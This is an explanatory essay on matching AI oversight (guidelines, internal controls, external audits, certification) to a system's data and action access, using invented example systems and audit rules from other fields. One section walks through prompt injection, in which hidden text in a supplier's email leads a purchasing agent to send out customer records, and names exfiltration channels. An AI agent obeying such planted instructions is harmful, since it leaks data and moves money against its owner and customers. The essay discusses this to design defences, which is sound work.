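# Choosing oversight for AI systems by their access to data and actions, and when external audits are required

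## The four oversight mechanisms and the two meanings of access

Oversight of an AI system means checking that it does what it should, and acting when it does not. An organisation that builds or uses such a system has four main ways to do this. It can write guidelines, which are principles or rules of conduct that nobody outside the organisation checks. It can apply internal controls to itself, such as permissions, approvals, logs, tests and internal audit. It can undergo an external audit, in which an outside party examines the system against stated criteria and writes a report. The auditor is independent of both the developer (the organisation that builds the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it on or for others). Finally, it can seek certification, which is a formal statement by an authorised body, valid for a set period, that a product, system or organisation meets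 a standard.

The debate over whether the law should require external audits has gone on longest in hiring, credit and facial recognition. A hiring tool can reject an application before anyone reads it. A credit model can determine whether a household gets a mortgage, and at what price. A false match by a facial recognition system can lead police to arrest the wrong person. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the people and firms that audit AI systems, lists wrongful arrests and mortgages wrongly denied to people of colour among the documented harms.

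### Four questions about each mechanism

The mechanisms differ in who checks, against what criteria, with what evidence, and in what happens when the system falls short.

| | Who checks | Criteria | Evidence | If the system fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Nobody outside the organisation, and often nobody in particular inside it | The organisation's own principles, usually broad | None required | Managers decide |
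| Internal controls | Staff, or contractors whom the organisation directs | Its own policies and limits, sometimes a public framework | Potentially everything: code, data, logs, staff | The organisation repairs or withdraws the system, or accepts the risk |
| External audit | An independent party | Criteria fixed before the work begins | Whatever the auditor gets to see | The report records the failure; any penalty comes from a law, a contract or publicity |
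| Certification | An authorised body | A published standard | Usually an audit, repeated at intervals | The body refuses or withdraws the certificate, which can close a market to the product |

These mechanisms often build on one another. A certificate usually rests on an audit, and an external auditor often works from the logs and test results that internal controls produce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models, as a complement to internal safety work and regulation rather than a replacement for either.

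### One CV-ranking tool under each mechanism

Suppose an employer buys a tool that sorts each CV into a job category, gives it a score between 0 and 1, and recommends an interview for everyone above a cut-off. (Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, use a pipeline of this shape as an illustration.)

In its guidelines, the employer might tell recruiters to treat the scores as advice and to use the tool fairly. An applicant who reads them learns what the employer intends, but not whether the tool scores women lower than men or whether recruiters ever open a CV below the cut-off. "Fairly" is also hard to apply with four hundred CVs waiting. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that many published AI frameworks are likewise too general to put into practice, or too hard for non-technical staff to use.

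Internal controls can reveal far more. The employer can restrict the tool to CVs for open vacancies, log every score and every recruiter override, and compare men's and women's scores before launch. Such checks sometimes stop a bad tool. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against female applicants, a case that made headlines in 2018. *Who Audits the Auditors?* treats the case as an exception, because companies seldom publish what their own reviewers find or show whether they acted on it. A rejected applicant therefore cannot tell whether the employer was careful. Internal reviewers also answer to managers who may not welcome their findings. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

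An external auditor could take the past year's applications and compare how often the tool recommended people from each group, which is close to what New York City's bias-audit law requires. Outsiders would then know how the tool did on that criterion over that year, but not whether high scorers turn out to be good at the job, unless the criteria covered that too, or whether the tool misreads CVs with an unusual layout. People tend to think an audit guarantees more than the auditor's mandate covers, which Brundage and colleagues call the expectations gap.

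*Who Audits the Auditors?* describes two very different audits of candidate-screening products. For the company pymetrics, outside researchers examined the code and tested the product on deliberately biased data. For HireVue, a consultancy called ORCAA read documents and interviewed people inside and outside the company. Critics objected that pymetrics marketed its study as a "third-party audit" even though it had funded the study and its own employees had co-written it. HireVue's critics said that the company misrepresented the findings and required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the report.

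Certification would give the employer a different kind of information. If the vendor holds a certificate for its management system (its procedures for handling risk, data, complaints and so on), an authorised body has examined those procedures and found that they meet the standard. The employer still wouldn't know how the tool ranked anybody, since a company can follow good procedures and sell a biased product. A certificate for the product itself would be more informative, but only about the version examined. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) points out that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) keeps separate rules for bodies that certify management systems and bodies that certify products. A buyer should find out which kind of certificate a vendor is offering.

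Two cautions apply to either kind. First, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's standard vocabulary, reserves "certification" for a statement by an independent party. A vendor's statement about itself is a "declaration", even if the vendor calls it a certification. The vocabulary also states that a statement of conformity does not in itself give any contractual or legal guarantee. Second, certificates can go out of date. Developers change AI systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues think that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The problem is worse for a certificate that is valid for years.

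### First, second and third parties

The usual labels for who does the checking come from the certification of manufactured goods. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a first party provides the thing under examination, a second party has a user's interest in it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. The vendor is a first party when it tests its own CV tool, the employer is a second party when it tests the tool before buying it, and an independent laboratory with no stake in the purchase would be a third party. A consultant from another firm who acts for the vendor and under its control still counts as a first party.

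Writers on AI use the same labels differently, and they disagree about the most common case in practice, an outside auditor whom the vendor pays. *Who Audits the Auditors?* and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) call this auditor "second-party" and reserve "third-party" for people who have no contract with the company. Cen and Alur call the paid auditor "external" and use "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits whom the company has not hired. Raji and colleagues describe third-party auditors as ostensibly independent parties engaged specifically to do the audit, and observe that investigations by journalists and academics do not conventionally count as audits. In *Pragmatic auditing*, a second-party auditor can be another team in the same organisation.

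Readers can therefore conclude very little from the phrase "third-party audit" on a vendor's website. It is more useful to ask who chose and paid the auditor, and whether the vendor could have blocked the report's publication.

An audit can be external even if the vendor pays for it, provided that the vendor does not control it. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the company, or if the company pays for the audit under rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Such safeguards might include a ban on selling the client other services, or legal liability for false assurance. Several of these writers work for BABL AI, a firm that carries out such audits, so they have an interest in allowing payment. But companies pay their financial auditors too, and a rule against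 all payment would leave few people to do the work.

### How an audit differs from a test, an impact assessment and an inspection

ISO/IEC defines an audit as a process of obtaining relevant information about something and evaluating that information objectively to determine how far the thing fulfils specified requirements. Somebody has to set those requirements before the audit starts, which separates an audit from several other activities that people often call audits.

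A test determines one or more characteristics of a system by a set procedure. For example, running a thousand CVs through the tool and recording each group's average score is a test. An auditor might use the result as evidence, but would also ask whether the sample was suitable and whether the gap between groups breaches the criterion. A test can miss whatever its procedure leaves out. Raji and colleagues cite the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which for years ran regular tests of facial recognition products without measuring differences between demographic groups.

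An impact assessment is a documented forecast of a system's effects on people, usually written by the developer or deployer. According to Lam and colleagues, an audit has to reach a determination, such as pass or fail, that others can act on, while an impact assessment produces something more open, such as a ranked list of risks. For the CV tool, an assessor might ask what will happen to applicants with career gaps, or to those who cannot use the online form, long before anybody has a criterion for either. This breadth is an advantage, but the organisation is judging its own plans, which is a weakness. Usage of this term varies too. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) describes a scheme in which one kind of impact assessment comes before launch and another evaluates the actual effects afterwards.

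Lawmakers and scholars blur the distinction, so a reader can easily mistake a duty to write a forecast for a duty to let in an outsider. Cen and Alur list Canada's directive on automated decision-making among laws that require audits, but under it federal institutions fill in a questionnaire, which had 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation when they described it. They also list the impact assessments required by EU data protection law, which the organisation handling the data typically carries out itself.

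A regulator's inspection differs from an ordinary external audit in the authority behind it. A regulator can typically demand records and impose penalties, and the organisation does not get to choose its inspector. On the other hand, regulators have limited staff. Across the fields that Raji and colleagues surveyed, public inspections appeared more likely to follow a complaint or a judgement of risk than to cover everyone. The standards bodies do not agree on where regulators belong among the three parties. ISO/IEC gives them as an example of a second party, acting for the users of a product. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) place statutory and regulatory audits under third-party, and NIST's *Conformity Assessment Basics* give government a separate, fourth role. (In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, "inspection" is also a technical term for examining an object and determining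 whether it conforms, which a private firm can do.)

Sources disagree even on what an audit covers. Kim and colleagues use "audit" for work that examines a system's outcomes and "assurance" for work that also covers the process behind them. *Pragmatic auditing* reports that ISO tends to do nearly the opposite, using "audit" for processes and "evaluation" for products. But the 2020 ISO/IEC vocabulary lists both processes and products as things one can audit. A buyer therefore has to check the scope stated in each report.

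Industries with a longer history of auditing have clearer standards for what an audit should involve. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take three conditions from aerospace: the auditors are independent and external, they follow a traceable process under a standard, and they gather evidence at the same level as the requirement. Under the last condition, if the requirement for the CV tool concerns who gets an interview, a test of the scoring model alone cannot show that the employer meets it, because the cut-off and the recruiters also affect who gets one. AI auditing still falls short of these conditions. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed a method instead of applying an existing one.

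### System access and auditor access

"Access" has two meanings in writing about AI oversight, and authors rarely say which one they intend.

System access covers the data an AI system can read (data access) and the things it can change or set in motion (action access). The Singapore government uses "access" this way in its guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement by the country's digital ministry, warns that agents may have access to sensitive data and be able to update a customer database or make a payment. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital media and communications, ties the risk to the scope of an agent's actions, whether they are reversible, and how independently the agent acts. It suggests that organisations limit agents' access to tools and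 outside systems at the planning stage.

Auditor access is what the person checking the system may see, which can be only its outputs or also its internal workings, training data, documents and staff. Cen and Alur use access in this sense when they argue that a meaningful audit requires at least black-box access, which lets the auditor choose inputs to the system and observe its outputs. There are several grades of access above this. They argue that training data alone is not enough, because developers can build very different models from the same data. But an auditor with only black-box access cannot tell what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. For audits of leading AI companies, Brundage and colleagues ask for much more, including governance records and interviews with staff.

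The phrase "access to personal data" can refer to the system's access or the auditor's. System access affects which oversight mechanism a system needs, because it limits the harm the system can do directly. Auditor access affects what an audit can find, and increasing either kind of access does not increase the other.

Suppose the vendor upgrades the CV tool so that it can read applicants' emails and send rejections without a recruiter's approval. Its system access has grown a great deal, and so has the case for stricter oversight. But if the auditor still receives only a file of scores, as in the previous year, and the scoring has not changed, the auditor could give the new version the same clean report as the old one. The file would not show that the tool can now read emails and reject applicants on its own.

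## Recording what a system can read and what it can do

The employer with the upgraded CV tool needed to know that the tool could now open emails and send rejections. An access record sets out such facts in a page or two before anyone decides who should check the system. Without one, people tend to judge a product by its name, and a chatbot that gives opening hours and one that issues refunds may both be called "assistant".

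Each record covers one installation and lists the model, the accounts it logs in with, the tools it can use (programs for searching, sending, paying and so on) and any other systems it can instruct. The model's name alone is not enough, because the same model can draft letters in one department and move money in another.

### What to write down

Data access has four grades, from lowest to highest: public, internal, personal and legally protected. Internal data is the organisation's own unpublished material, such as contracts and source code. Personal data is about identifiable people. Legally protected data is given extra protection by law, as health records and fingerprints are in many countries. A system's grade should reflect the most sensitive data it can open, even if its job never requires that data. For example, an assistant that reads the staff handbook from a folder that also contains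 sick notes is graded "legally protected".

Action access has five grades.

| Grade | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reads or watches, and proposes nothing | Counts incoming emails |
| Recommends | Produces a score, draft or proposal that a person can ignore | Suggests a reply |
| Acts after approval | Takes a step once a person has agreed to it | Sends the reply when a clerk clicks "send" |
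| Acts alone within limits | Takes steps unasked, up to a set boundary | Refunds up to €50 |
| Acts alone and can pass authority on | Also gives other systems permission to act | Splits a job among several agents and lends them its logins |

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme with almost the same five steps, from "observe only" to "execute and delegate". The scheme also separates autonomy from permission, so an organisation can let an agent take part in a payment without letting it complete the payment alone.

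Three further entries describe how bad a mistake could get. The first, reversibility, is how easily someone could undo the system's worst action. For example, a deleted file may be recoverable from a backup, but a leaked medical record can't be made private again. The second, the number of people affected, should count everyone the system could reach before anyone noticed a fault. The third is whether outsiders can feed the system text, for instance through emails, web pages or uploaded documents.

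### Three systems on record

The three systems below are invented. B is the CV tool before its upgrade.

| | A: drafting assistant | B: CV-ranking tool | C: purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | Drafts briefings from published government reports | Scores applicants and suggests whom to interview | Orders stock for a wholesaler and pays suppliers |
| Data | Public | Legally protected | Personal |
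| Action | Recommends | Recommends | Acts alone within limits (€2,000 per payment) |
| Reversibility | Easy: an employee deletes the draft | Easy until somebody else gets the job | Hard: payments and leaked records rarely come back |
| People affected | Readers of the briefing | 400 applicants per vacancy | 40,000 customers, plus suppliers |
| Text from outsiders | Yes, the reports | Yes, the CVs | Yes, suppliers' emails |

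Several of these entries depend on how people use the system. A's data grade stays at "public" only as long as employees don't paste confidential notes into it. B gets the top data grade because some applicants mention an illness to explain a career gap. Its action grade is more doubtful, because if recruiters never open a CV below the cut-off, B is rejecting people, whatever the vendor calls it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) makes the same distinction in lending. A credit model that only scores borrowers has different legal consequences and risks from an agent that also turns an applicant down and records the refusal.

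C can pay out up to €2,000 at a time but has no daily limit, so fifty payments in one night could total €100,000. The record should therefore state limits per action and per day.

### Private data, outside text and a way to send things out

B has a higher data grade than C, but C is much easier for an outsider to use against its owner. C can read customers' records, read emails from people outside the company, and send emails. A purchasing agent might reasonably need each of these abilities, but together they let a stranger obtain the customer list without breaking into any system, by emailing C instructions to send it.

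The weakness arises because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Suppose someone posing as a supplier sends a quotation with a line in white lettering that asks for the full customer list "for delivery planning". If C follows the line as an instruction, it looks up the records and attaches them to its reply, using only permissions that the company gave it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that a compromised input can become a tool call with the agent's own authority, so the attacker can take actions as well as see data.

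This particular theft fails if any one of the three abilities is missing. A reads outsiders' text but has no private data to leak. An applicant could hide a line in a CV that raises their own score in B, but B cannot send them the other applicants' files. For C, the company could have a separate program with no access to customer records handle the suppliers' emails. That would help only if the program could not get the customer records through C, because two connected agents can have all three abilities between them even when the record of each one's abilities looks harmless.

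Outgoing channels are easy to miss. A system that can open web pages can send data out in the addresses it requests, and one that can make bank transfers can put it in the reference field. Other combinations of access matter too. C could pay a forged invoice without reading any customer data, because that requires only outside text and the authority to make payments.

### How the published schemes compare

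*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role left to the user. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and tasks with the agent. At level 3 the agent leads and consults the user for expertise and preferences. At level 4 the user is an approver whom the agent contacts only when it gets stuck or needs approval for a consequential step. At level 5 the user is an observer with activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

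These levels describe how independently an agent works but not what it can do, which Feng and colleagues treat separately as "agency". In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator may run all day without supervision, which gives it high autonomy and low agency. Another agent may have many tools but keep stopping to ask. A buyer who knows only that an agent is "level 5" therefore can't tell whether it can only do arithmetic or can also pay invoices.

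The levels also don't match the action grades one-to-one. "Acts after approval" could describe level 1, where the user plans the work and agrees to each suggested step, or level 4, where the agent plans everything and asks about a few steps. Feng and colleagues worry that level 4 users will approve requests without reading them, and that an agent may fail to recognise which steps are consequential. They add that a level 4 agent carries much the same risk as a level 5 agent if one simple approval lets it do the same thing. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, adopts the five levels, with more rigorous controls at each higher one. That is a reasonable starting point, but how carefully the approver reads requests may matter more than whether an agent is rated level 4 or level 5.

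Autonomy labels can also mislead. Two vendors could both advertise a "consultant-level" agent and mean nearly opposite things, because autonomy scales use the term differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets several of these scales side by side. On one, the AI is the consultant and contributes only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent takes the initiative.

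Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The body would then run its own private tests. To measure autonomy, Feng and colleagues suggest starting the agent on a task with no help and adding user involvement in each round until it reaches a set success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate determines the level. A weak agent needs more help than a strong one, so this test partly measures capability, which they want to keep separate from autonomy. A buyer would also need a separate record of the data the agent can open, since the certificate would cover only its level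 of autonomy.

Singapore's framework for AI agents, which IMDA launched in January 2026 and updated on 20 May, advises organisations to assess each use by data access, access to external systems, level of autonomy and task complexity, according to Blockport's *Singapore tightens agentic AI guidance for physical systems*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the update covers multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily). Compliance is voluntary, though Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

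Darapaneni and colleagues divide an agent's authority into four sets of permissions: the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may call and the actions it may take. They present this as their own proposal, and no standard defines it yet. The permissions on inferences are the most useful addition. B might infer from an applicant's clubs and career gaps that she is religious or has been ill, even if she never said so. An inferred fact about an identifiable person can itself be personal data. Separating tools from actions helps with C, which might be allowed to use the payment program but only to pay suppliers on an approved list. An access record can cover both points with a line for likely inferences and a line for the limits on each tool.

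### Access inside AI companies

Developers often give a model far wider access inside the company than in the version customers use. Kwon and Casper (2026) compare the two in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. Customers typically reach a model through an interface that restricts, meters and logs their use, and the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Inside the company, staff may use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. An internal system may read the company's private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Some employees can also rewrite its standing instructions or change which tools it connects to.

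On the action scale, the same model might only make recommendations when a customer uses it, but act alone, with authority it can delegate, when its developer does. A record of the public product contains very little information about the internal one, so each needs its own record. Kwon and Casper describe what internal access can include, but they could not survey how common it is because outsiders cannot reliably find out which systems a company runs internally. Customers can also grant wide access to their own systems, as the wholesaler did with C, but an AI company's internal system may be able to change the models that everyone else will use next.

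### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Companies that only use AI can also misjudge an internal tool. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned whom he worked with. In September a fake recruiter approached another engineer, who later downloaded a coding test containing malware. On 20 October the attackers used a compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they ran a malicious script against the service that signs transfers out of the exchange's wallets.

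The theft took many steps, and the AI tool was involved in one of them. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the other steps were classic ones that needed no AI model, and included an over-broad deployment permission. In late November, Binance's co-CEO, He Yi, said that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's AI push, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). Binance is now restricting staff to the information their jobs require, and has invited three outside security companies to audit it. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reported that He Yi also said the theft might be connected to overly broad access granted when Binance introduced internal AI tools, but that the final technical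 cause had not been established.

It is too early to say that a better record would have prevented the theft, but the case exposes a weak point in such records. People writing a record for a tool that only employees use can easily overlook that an outsider who controls an employee's computer can feed the tool text. The record for an internal tool should also cover what someone could do with it from a stolen laptop.

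### How records go wrong

Inherited permissions are a common source of error in these records. Suppose the wholesaler saves time by installing C under the purchasing manager's login. C can now open everything the manager can, including a payroll folder that nobody thought about, and can perhaps approve the payments above €2,000 that were supposed to need a human signature. The record still lists only the access C needs for its job. Giving C its own account would make any difference between the record and C's actual access visible.

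Some tools never get recorded, such as a web browser or code-running program that a vendor included, or a shared calendar that an employee connected. Code execution needs particular scrutiny, because a system that can write and run programs may be able to do things for which it has no dedicated tool. The record should also cover memory. Darapaneni and colleagues say that most organisations have no retention rule for what their AI systems remember between sessions, because nobody decided to store it. Whoever draws up the record should work from the system's settings and logs, then ask the system to do a few things that, according to the record, it cannot do.

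Even an accurate record goes out of date. The wholesaler might raise C's payment limit for the Christmas rush and forget to lower it. Later it might add a second agent to negotiate prices and let C share its login with that agent, which moves C to the highest action grade. Neither change looks like a new system, so nobody repeats the approval. Feng and colleagues would treat a new tool or environment as grounds for renewing an autonomy certificate, with a quicker procedure for minor updates. The same rule suits an access record. The record should carry a date, and someone should review it whenever an account, data source, tool, limit or connected system changes. Systems that change continuously, as Kwon and Casper describe inside AI companies, also need a fixed review date, because there may be no release to prompt a review.

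## Choosing a mechanism for a given level of access

An access record shows what a system can reach. Choosing oversight also requires working out whom a mistake would hurt and who would notice it. The procedure below combines these facts.

1. Take away any access that the system's job does not require.
2. If little access remains, and the people who use the output would see a mistake and could undo it, guidelines may be enough.
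3. If the system reads personal or legally protected data, or takes any action itself, add internal controls.
4. If a fault would harm outsiders who could not detect it, and the organisation gains by not looking for it, add an external audit.
5. If a vendor sells the same product to many buyers and rarely changes it, and a settled standard exists, ask for a certificate.

Removing unneeded access comes first because it is usually the cheapest step. If C, the purchasing agent, can order stock without seeing customers' records, the wholesaler should block that access before paying anyone to check how C handles the records.

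Guidelines may be enough for A, the drafting assistant, because an employee reads each draft and can delete a bad one. Low access alone would not justify relying on guidelines. An assistant that translates the same public reports for staff who cannot read the original language would have almost the same access record as A, but nobody would spot a mistranslated figure.

Internal controls become necessary at step 3 because guidelines only influence people. A written rule that C must not pay more than €2,000 will not stop a €3,000 payment if the payment program accepts it. Private data needs controls even when the system takes no action, because nobody can undo a leak. Darapaneni and colleagues use "access control" for limits on the data a system may read, and "action control" for limits, applied when the system acts, on everything else it may do. B, the CV-ranking tool, mostly needs access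 control, while C needs both. The need for controls is less clear for unpublished business data, such as a draft contract, because the organisation itself bears most of the loss from a leak.

Both conditions in step 4 matter. A supplier that C fails to pay will complain, and if C overpays, the wholesaler loses its own money and so has a strong reason to find out why. With B, by contrast, a rejected applicant sees a polite email but not other applicants' scores. If the employer compared men's and women's scores and found a gap, it would have to fix or abandon a tool it had paid for, and might also create evidence for a lawsuit. It can avoid both, without any bad faith, by never making the comparison.

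A certificate makes sense when many buyers would otherwise each pay for the same examination, and when the product stays the same long enough for the result to apply to all of them.

| | A: drafting assistant | B: CV-ranking tool | C: purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Yes, and probably enough | Yes, on how recruiters use the scores | Yes, on who may change C's limits |
| Internal controls | Optional, such as a block on uploading confidential files | Yes: restricted data, logs, comparison of scores by group | Yes: its own account, payment limits per day, approved suppliers, logs |
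| External audit | No | Yes, of who gets an interview | Only of the customer records, and only if C must keep access to them |
| Certification | No | Possibly, for the vendor's product, but it would not cover the employer's cut-off | No, because the wholesaler assembled C for itself |

Whether C needs an external audit depends on which risk is considered, because its two main risks fall on different people. The wholesaler bears the loss from a bad payment immediately, while customers whose details leak may never learn which company was responsible.

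The mechanisms accumulate, so an organisation that reaches step 4 still needs everything from steps 2 and 3. After an audit of B, for example, somebody in the company still has to notice when a new version starts to behave differently.

### Four rules that already scale oversight

Older rules in other fields also increase checking step by step. They are a useful test of the procedure because organisations have had to apply them.

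#### Payment cards

Merchants that handle card data must meet a common security standard, PCI DSS, but the card networks require different proof from different merchants. Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI* sets four merchant levels by the number of transactions a year. Level 1 merchants have more than six million and need an annual assessment that ends in a formal report. Level 2 merchants have between one million and six million and complete a self-assessment questionnaire. A qualified assessor must also validate their compliance if they use one of three versions of the questionnaire. Level 3 merchants have more than 20,000 online transactions, and Level 4 covers all other merchants. Mastercard does not require merchants at Levels 3 and 4 to validate their compliance, but the merchants' banks must show that they are managing the risk.

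Even Level 1 merchants can use an internal assessor. Mastercard accepts a report signed by a certified employee or, unless the law forbids it, by an executive of the merchant. Visa's *PCI DSS compliance* similarly allows an internal assessor if a company officer signs. Mastercard requires an outside assessor only for Level 1 service providers, which handle card data for other businesses. These include all third-party processors, whatever their size, and payment facilitators with more than 300,000 transactions a year.

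The stricter rule for service providers fits step 4, since a processor's mistakes fall largely on other firms and their customers. The rule for large merchants fits less well, because cardholders cannot inspect a shop's servers either. It may be looser because Visa can charge a merchant's bank when the merchant breaks the standard, which gives the bank a financial reason to check that the merchant's paperwork is honest. No bank has a similar reason to check an employer that uses B.

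Visa also rewards merchants for reducing their exposure, much as step 1 would. Eligible US merchants no longer have to verify compliance if at least 75% of their transactions go through chip terminals, validated encryption or tokens that stand in for card numbers. The certification company BSI says that card networks and banks can also assign a merchant a higher level than the thresholds require, at any time and for any reason, though they very rarely do.

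#### Industrial safety

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It scales the assessor's independence to the harm that a failure could cause. In a draft of the standard, the IEC (1997), the international standards body for electrical technology, gave these minimums:

| Worst typical consequence | Minimum independence of the assessor |
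|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person or independent department |
| Several deaths | Independent department or independent organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

In the two middle rows, the stricter option becomes more appropriate if the design or technology is new, the system is complex, its features are not standardised, or there is little experience with similar designs. Under the draft, an organisation could go below the minimum but was supposed to write down why. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the corresponding table from the 2010 edition, which keeps the same steps for the four "safety integrity levels", the standard's grades of how dependable a safety function has to be.

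The draft let a firm use its own specialists as an "independent organisation" if their management and resources were separate from the development team's. The IEC later gave the same explanation in guidance that Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reprints.

Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) says the scale protects against people confirming what they already believe about their own work. It warns that many companies discover the problem late, when their assessors are already part of the delivery team. Intertek and Yokogawa both sell independent assessments, so they benefit from strict readings of the rule, but the timing problem is real. The draft requires an assessment before the hazard is present. The equivalent for C is an assessment before it can make its first payment.

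The five-step procedure does not adjust for novelty and should include this adjustment. Few companies have run a purchasing agent for long. If the wholesaler cannot decide whether C's controls need a reviewer from another team or another firm, its inexperience is a reason to choose the outside firm.

#### Cybersecurity in the EU

The EU's Cybersecurity Act requires both a deeper examination and a more independent examiner at higher assurance levels. Prighter's *TITLE III (Art. 46 - 65)*, a privately published copy of that part of the law, lists three levels, which depend on the probability and impact of an incident in the product's intended use. At "basic", the evaluation includes at least a review of the technical documents. At "substantial", evaluators check that the product has no publicly known vulnerabilities and test whether its security functions work. At "high", they also attack the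 product to see whether it would withstand skilled intruders with significant resources.

Manufacturers may assess their own products only at "basic", and only where the certification scheme allows it. A manufacturer that issues its own statement takes responsibility for the product's compliance. A certificate at "substantial" or above is also one way to show that certain important products comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman). The framework may change, because the European Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act in January 2026 (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*).

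The five steps help to decide who should check a system, but not how thoroughly, so these levels cover that. An outside auditor who only reads the wholesaler's security policy would be independent but would probably miss the line of white text in a supplier's email. An employee who tests C with fifty quotations containing hidden instructions may find more problems than an outsider with a checklist.

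#### Automated decisions in Canada

Canada's federal departments must score an automated decision system before they launch it. The questionnaire they use, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has grown since Cen and Alur described it and now has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions carry up to 169 points, and the percentage scored determines the project's level: up to 25% is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. Questions about data account for up to 55 points and questions about impact for up to 52, so the score reflects both the data a system uses and its effects on people.

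The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* bases the amount of review on the system's impact level. Level I systems need no review. Levels II and III need at least one expert, and Level IV needs at least two, who produce two independent reports. The department publishes the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use. But the department selects the reviewers and may pay them, and they can be civil servants. The guide recommends experts from outside the department and warns that two departments may look biased if they review each other's systems.

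Other duties increase with the level. Before its June 2025 amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A Level IV system also needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

Two features of the scoring could put a project at too low a level. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must select the lowest-scoring option. And a project that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% off its risk score. For example, a project with 90 risk points would score 53%, which is Level III, but the discount would lower it to 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. The older text allowed Level II decisions without direct human involvement. Reviewers first check the department's answers, which should catch some errors, but a project that the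 department scores at Level I gets no reviewer.

#### Where the precedents agree

The four rules support graded oversight in which higher levels keep the requirements of lower ones and add to them. A small shop has to meet the same card-security standard as a supermarket chain, and a product at the EU's "high" level also has to pass the checks for known vulnerabilities that apply at "substantial".

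They give weaker support for always requiring an outside firm at the top level. Large merchants, industrial companies with a separate safety unit and Canadian departments can all use reviewers from their own organisation, or at least from the same government. Often, however, someone else has power over the outcome, such as the merchant's bank or, at Canada's Level IV, the Treasury Board. An organisation that wants to use an internal reviewer for a system like B should therefore be able to name someone outside the project who can see the findings and stop the launch.

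### Why access alone is a poor trigger

None of these rules depends mainly on what actions a system can take, and it would be a mistake if they did. A rule that required audits only for systems with high action access would cover a program that reorders printer paper but exempt B. B only makes recommendations, but its scores affect whether 400 people get a chance at a job.

Adding data access to the trigger helps only a little. If the vendor strips out the health details that give B its top data grade, the grade falls, but the same applicants may still lose interviews. If the vendor also removes names and gender, and the employer keeps no separate record of them, an auditor will find it harder to tell whether B treats women worse.

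The five steps avoid this problem because step 4 does not depend on access. A system's access is a good guide to the controls it needs, but whether it needs an external audit depends mostly on how people use it and who bears the consequences of its mistakes.

For this reason, many laws start from how a system is used. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A federal department could not exempt a tool like B just because a human makes the final choice. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act also sets duties by risk class. A commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, gives hiring tools as an example of the high-risk class.

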